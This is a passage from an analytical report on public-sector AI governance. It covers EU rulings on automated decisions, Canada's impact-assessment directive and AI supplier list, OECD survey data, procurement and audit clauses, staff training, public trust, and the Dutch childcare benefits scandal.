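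This narrows the loophole that Green had criticised. A government office can no longer assume that an official's signature takes a system outside Article 22. The case was about private lenders, though, and "heavily" is open to interpretation. Recording how often staff depart from the score would help an office show that they really make the decisions.

In the later case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). MLex (2025) adds that the organisation must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the organisation believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must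 inform an authority or court, which will balance the interests.

The report's advice to explain anyway was therefore right, and an office that followed it in 2019 was better prepared for the rulings. The Court's standard is close to Etalab's individual explanation. Publishing source code alone would not meet it, since few claimants could use the code to work out what had happened in their own case. Both rulings concern automated decisions, so they are less helpful to someone whose case was actually decided by an official with some advice from software.

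### Canada's Directive and New York's task force

The report's main example of accountability in practice is Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal government published in April 2019 and made compulsory from April 2020. Before an agency builds an automated decision system or changes one significantly, its leaders must complete an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results. The answers determine the system's impact level, from 1 for brief and reversible effects to 4 for significant and irreversible ones.

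Part of the background was a set of pilots that used algorithms to sort applications for temporary visas from China and India. Some of the sample questions in "Hello, World" show what an official would have to consider for a system of that kind:

| Question | What it raises for a visa system |
|---|---|
| Is the project in an area of intense public scrutiny? | Immigration usually is |
| Are the clients particularly vulnerable? | Some applicants may be, such as those with urgent family reasons to travel |
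| Does the system replace a human decision? | It depends on whether it only sorts files or also approves some |
| Are the effects reversible? | A tourist can apply again, but someone who misses a funeral cannot get it back |
| Can the system give reasons, and can staff override it? | Without both, an appeal would be hard to conduct |

The level then determines what the agency must do about peer review, public notice, human involvement, explanation, testing, staff training and contingency planning, and whose approval it needs. Green quotes the rule that for decisions likely to have a "high" or "very high" impact, "the final decision must be made by a human". The answer about reversibility could therefore affect whether a person or a program makes the final decision on an application.

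The Directive does not name specific technologies, so it applies to a simple set of rules as well as to deep learning. But the agency grades its own system and has a reason to prefer a low level, so publication is an important check. The rule for the highest levels also relies on human review, so its effectiveness depends on the reviewers' training, time and incentives.

There is little evidence of how well the system works. Canadian officials told the OECD in 2019 that agencies were already changing their behaviour to comply, and the report says that Germany and Mexico had moved to adopt versions of the questionnaire. In its 2026 *Outlook*, the OECD still describes the assessment as mandatory, with published results. It also lists Canada, Australia and Estonia as the only members that require agencies to record their AI uses in a central repository. The system has lasted, but that doesn't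 show how many agencies comply or whether applicants get better decisions.

New York City's mayor instead announced a task force of officials, academics, lawyers, technologists and civil society groups to recommend, by December 2019, procedures for reviewing the city's automated systems. Berryhill and colleagues present it as the city's approach to monitoring AI, but the task force could only advise. It published its report in November 2019, after some members complained that the city would not tell them which systems it was using. Canada's questionnaire at least produces a public record for each system.

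### Safeguards in OECD countries and the EU AI Act

Most governments have yet to adopt the kind of procedure that the report recommended. The OECD's 2025 survey gives the number of countries with each safeguard:

| Safeguard | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committee | 12 |
| Audit after deployment | 11 |
| Law or other formal standard on transparency | 11 |
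| Open algorithm register | 6 |

Twenty-five countries had neither a transparency standard nor a register. At least ten of them were among the 21 countries that acknowledged that transparency about algorithms is important. Thirty countries had an oversight or advisory body for AI. Of these bodies, 27 wrote guidelines or codes of conduct, but fewer did auditing or enforcement.

The Dutch register lists over 1,300 algorithms and the British one 131, though the difference may reflect reporting more than use. Ten countries have a central repository but don't require agencies to contribute to it, so any public register drawn from one may be incomplete.

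The survey does not cover the United States. According to the OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a White House policy of April 2025 requires US federal agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses every year and apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI".

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that this oversight covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy. Someone overseeing a recruitment system would have to consider EU discrimination law, and not just accept the supplier's statistical measure of fairness. The behaviour of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that this is a lot to expect of one reviewer.

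Under the Act as adopted in 2024, public bodies that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26), much as the report had advised. They will also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most such systems (Article 27).

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, a welfare office in the EU has to comply with the GDPR and its own government's requirements. In most of the countries that the OECD surveyed, those requirements did not include a risk assessment of the AI.

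## Buying systems, training staff and keeping public trust

An office can test a system for bias or explain its results only if the supplier's contract allows it. Berryhill and colleagues doubt that governments will secure such rights through their usual arm's-length procurement, in which an office sets out detailed legal and technical requirements and a firm delivers what they describe. That suits products the buyer can describe in advance, such as vans. In 2019 AI had no mature market and few standards, so officials struggled to write contracts that would both get them a working service and limit the risks. Amsterdam's Smart Check later illustrated the difficulty. Its model failed in a live pilot despite improved test results, so a supplier could have met a contract requiring those results and still delivered a model that failed.

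"Hello, World" therefore recommends longer, more collaborative relationships with suppliers. Later in the same chapter, it advises governments to avoid long contracts that tie them to current or proprietary products (vendor lock-in). It does not reconcile these recommendations, which are in some tension because a supplier that has worked with an office for years knows its data and habits and is harder to replace. The advice makes most sense if the office maintains a long relationship through a series of short contracts and keeps whatever a new supplier would need.

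Barcelona, for example, began adding contract clauses that keep data collected from the public in public ownership. Under one of them, Vodafone had to give the city machine-readable data every month. Such a clause does more to prevent lock-in than a general resolution to stay flexible.

Berryhill and colleagues want suppliers to meet high standards of accountability, transparency, fairness and privacy. They fear that careless buying will entrench the largest firms. Britain was piloting rules that required diverse teams on AI projects.

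Many governments leave their agencies to work this out alone. In the OECD's 2025 survey, 21 of 36 countries gave central support for buying AI, while 32 had some form of funding for it, so at least 11 fund AI without giving agencies central help to buy it. The OECD warns that the resulting contracts may not properly cover audits, data rights, monitoring or how to leave the supplier.

### Canada's list of suppliers

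Canada's federal government had already tried to make buying AI quicker and more careful. In 2018 it invited firms to qualify for a list of approved AI suppliers. They had to show an interdisciplinary panel that they understood AI ethics, could deliver working systems and had access to skilled people. Berryhill and colleagues report 73 approved suppliers, while Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list* reports 74, out of 87 responses.

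Agencies can hold a faster competition among the listed firms. They can also pay several firms to develop early solutions to the same problem and compare the results before relying on any one firm. The list has three bands, which limit the value of the work to 1 million, 4 million and 37.5 million Canadian dollars. The lowest band is easier to enter so that small start-ups can qualify.

The list has lasted and grown. According to the Government of Canada's *Artificial intelligence source list*, a later page with the same title, agencies awarded the first contract in July 2019 and the number of suppliers reached 145. At least nine departments and agencies have used it, including those for immigration and employment. The Government of Canada's *Invitation to Qualify to Artificial Intelligence Source List* was still online in August 2026. By that October, its *List of interested Artificial Intelligence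 (AI) suppliers* had about 245 entries, although some firms appear twice. The firms range from local start-ups to Microsoft, Google Cloud and Palantir.

The ethical side looks weaker. Listed suppliers can pledge to ask their government clients for the results of the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the risk questionnaire that Canada's Directive requires. The Canadian government says the pledge is not legally binding and does not affect a firm's place on the list. Fewer than a third of the entries show that the supplier has made the pledge.

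The list also seems not to have been used for the largest deals. Global News reported in 2026 that Ottawa had spent more than $800 million on AI since 2023, including a $350 million contract with Dayforce to replace the government's troubled pay system and a $240 million investment in the AI company Cohere. The Dayforce contract is more than nine times the list's upper limit, and the Cohere deal was an investment rather than a purchase. The list may work well for small and medium-sized projects, but lock-in is probably a greater danger in a contract to run the whole government's payroll.

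### Source code and hosted models

Berryhill and colleagues want contracts to let the government inspect a system's source code, even if the supplier doesn't have to publish it. Auditors can then find out why the system made important decisions. Without such a clause, intellectual property law can prevent an office from checking the system for bias or correcting its mistakes.

This is good advice for simple software. If a program adds points for late payments and changes of address, an auditor can read the rules and spot a bad one. With machine learning, the code mainly sets out how the developers trained the model, so the auditor also needs the trained model and preferably the data. Some audits need no code. ProPublica found the unequal error rates in COMPAS by comparing its scores with what defendants did afterwards.

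The clause is least useful for general-purpose models, which developers train for many tasks and usually offer as a service on their own or a partner's computers. The OECD notes that risk-scoring tools are typically made for one purpose and acquired through formal processes, whereas staff can often use generative AI through a chat window, sometimes from a personal account. Public bodies also buy such services on a large scale. CFJC Today reported that the Bank of Canada had a $12.1 million agreement with Microsoft for the Copilot assistant.

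A general-purpose model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Specialists can only partly interpret these weights, and many suppliers will not share them. The supplier may also replace the model during the contract, so an audit of the version used in January would reveal little about a decision made in June.

Canada's veterans' department has spent money on an AI tool that summarises medical records for the officials who decide disability claims, according to CFJC Today. If such a tool left an injury out of a summary, its source code would probably not show why. The department would learn more from the original file, the summary, the instructions given to the model and a record of which version was used. It could also run the tool on files its staff already knew and count the omissions. A contract for a hosted model should therefore give the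 buyer logs, notice of changes and the right to test the model, whether or not it includes access to the source code.

Another option is an open-weight model, which a government can download and run itself. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe runs its own language model, according to the OECD's *Building an AI-ready public workforce* (2026). Running a model in-house gives an office control over its data and over when the model changes, and makes it less dependent on one supplier. It does not make the model's results much easier to explain. It also takes equipment and skill, and only 13 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey reported using specialised AI chips.

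Newer contract terms go further than the 2019 advice. Experts drafted the EU's voluntary model contractual AI clauses for public buyers, with the European Commission's support, and updated them in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The full version covers risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and audits. It also requires the supplier to help explain individual results, including the main factors behind them. This requirement is better than access to code because it gives the office an explanation it can pass on to the person affected. A supplier could meet it for a scoring model but would find it much harder to meet for a summary written by a language model.

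The US rules focus on commercial risks. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-22, which directs federal agencies to avoid being locked in to a supplier by using contract terms on moving data and models, transferring knowledge and making prices clear. Suppliers need an agency's explicit consent to train commercial models on non-public government data. A July 2025 executive order on "ideological neutrality" in language models lets suppliers show compliance through documents such as test results, and directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practical. US agencies may therefore have good terms for leaving a supplier but know little about how its model reached a result.

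Berryhill and colleagues do not foresee a supplier that wants to limit how a government uses its product. Anthropic did so when it sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A US appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, The Next Web reported that October.

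### What staff need to know

A right to audit is of little use to an office where nobody can read the results. Berryhill and colleagues describe different needs at each level, and the OECD's 2026 brief adds some detail:

| Group | What they need to know |
|---|---|
| Senior leaders | Which problems AI can address, what to ask about a project, and how the organisation will have to change |
| Service managers | Whether a product is fit for its purpose and fairly priced, and how to negotiate a contract and enforce it |
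| Technical specialists | How to build, test and maintain systems, and which legal and ethical limits apply |
| Front-line staff | What a system does well and badly, how to interpret its results, and how to protect the data they put into it |

"Hello, World" recommends that service managers have deeper technical knowledge than senior leaders, even when a contractor runs the service, because they have to hold the contractor to its promises. They also have to work closely with outside firms without coming under their influence. The OECD's later brief divides staff into general employees, leaders, and digital and data professionals, with no separate entry for service managers. That is a step backwards, because a manager could take the general course and still be unable to tell whether a supplier's accuracy figures are meaningful.

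Front-line staff also need to hear what will happen to their jobs. Berryhill and colleagues cite research that open communication about automation reduces stress. They advise against presenting AI as a way to cut staff, partly because they thought it unlikely to replace public employees in the short term. Seven years later, that reassurance is out of date. Kela, Finland's social security institution, uses AI to sort the documents attached to benefit applications, which the OECD reports saves an estimated 38 years of full-time work every year. Kela may well use that time for harder cases, but staff in a similar office would want to know how their work would change before the system arrived.

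### When to build skills in-house

Berryhill and colleagues see a strong case for in-house specialists where the work is security-sensitive, or where one team's lessons would help the rest of the organisation. Data protection law is another reason, because it is often easier to bring a specialist to the data than to send the data out. The OECD adds that in-house skills reduce dependence on suppliers and narrow the gap between what sellers and buyers know.

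The main obstacle is recruitment, since governments often have rigid hiring rules and pay less than technology firms. The 2019 advice includes retraining statisticians, exchanging staff with other organisations and offering fixed-term posts, as the US Digital Service did. A smaller body can share an expert, as Essex County Council in England did when it and the University of Essex jointly appointed a professor of data science as the council's chief scientific adviser. Most councils could probably find someone to question a supplier on their behalf, though few could build a language model.

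Training has become common, but much of it is general. In the OECD's survey, 32 of 36 countries had training programmes for AI in government, on these subjects:

| Subject of training | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Practical use of AI tools | 28 |
| Ethical use of AI tools | 22 |
| Data privacy and security | 20 |
| Using AI in public services | 13 |
| Using AI in policymaking | 13 |

An official is therefore more likely to learn how to write a prompt than how to redesign a benefits service around a model. The figures count programmes, so they do not show how many people attended or what they learned. The courses also differ in depth, from a one-hour online module at the French health insurance fund to an Austrian certificate that takes eight days within three years. The OECD cites evidence that courses work better with a trainer and with tasks from the participants' own jobs. An hour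 may be enough for someone who uses AI to tidy up emails, but not for someone who will negotiate audit rights.

Some of this training is late. The OECD notes that a significant share of public servants already use open tools such as ChatGPT at work, which can put personal data at risk. It also reports that 27 of 36 countries in the 2025 survey had ethical guidelines for generative AI, but only 7 had a framework for dealing with misuse or errors.

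### Public trust

Even with skilled staff and a good contract, a government may not win public trust. Berryhill and colleagues argue that people who do not trust a government to use AI ethically may avoid the services that use it or oppose their introduction. San Francisco, for example, had banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. "Hello, World" therefore advises governments to consult the public, explain how AI will affect services and allow outside scrutiny.

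To show that trust matters, "Hello, World" cites a Boston Consulting Group finding that support for government AI correlates with trust in government. This is weak evidence for the paper's advice, because the correlation does not show that consulting people about AI would change their minds. People who trust their government probably favour most of what it does, and good experiences at the tax office could raise both trust and support for AI.

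In experiments reported in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen asked people to judge an algorithm's role in a visa refusal and in a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the result increased trust more than opening the algorithm to inspection, although the effects differed between the two cases. This supports the advice in *Hello, World* on explaining decisions more than its advice on publishing information. A clear letter explaining the decision probably helps an individual claimant more than a public register of algorithms does, though a register may help journalists and auditors.

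People who are consulted may also reject a system, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did when it called for an end to Smart Check. An office that consults only to win support will have no plan for that. The council's objection was sound, and Amsterdam would have saved money by listening to it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The harm that Berryhill and colleagues feared from systems that detect benefit fraud had already happened in the Netherlands, though its full extent emerged only later. Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare, and from 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error or fraud. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims but had no information about why the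 model had selected them. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

When the tax authority investigated a family, it stopped payments and could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, which left some parents owing tens of thousands of euros. It refused a normal repayment plan to parents it decided had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Parents who objected often could not find out what they had done wrong, and some waited years for an answer. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

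Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government later recognised more. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before an election.

The case supports the report's warning, but the model was only one cause. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency, and the law, as the authority and the courts applied it, led to the harsh repayments. A fairer model would have flagged fewer innocent families, but a parent who had made a small mistake could still have faced financial ruin. Before an office connects a model to a penalty, it should therefore check whether the penalty is proportionate and whether people can realistically challenge it.

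Complaints could have exposed the pattern earlier if someone had collected and acted on them. In the OECD's survey, 15 of 36 countries involved service users when putting AI into practice, but only 8 had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about it. Ordinary appeals are still available, but they deal with one case at a time. Estonia requires every public service provider to offer an online feedback form, and its agencies have begun using the forms for AI services too. Of the 33 countries with a strategy for AI in government, 29 consulted large or established firms while writing it, and only 9 consulted under-represented groups.
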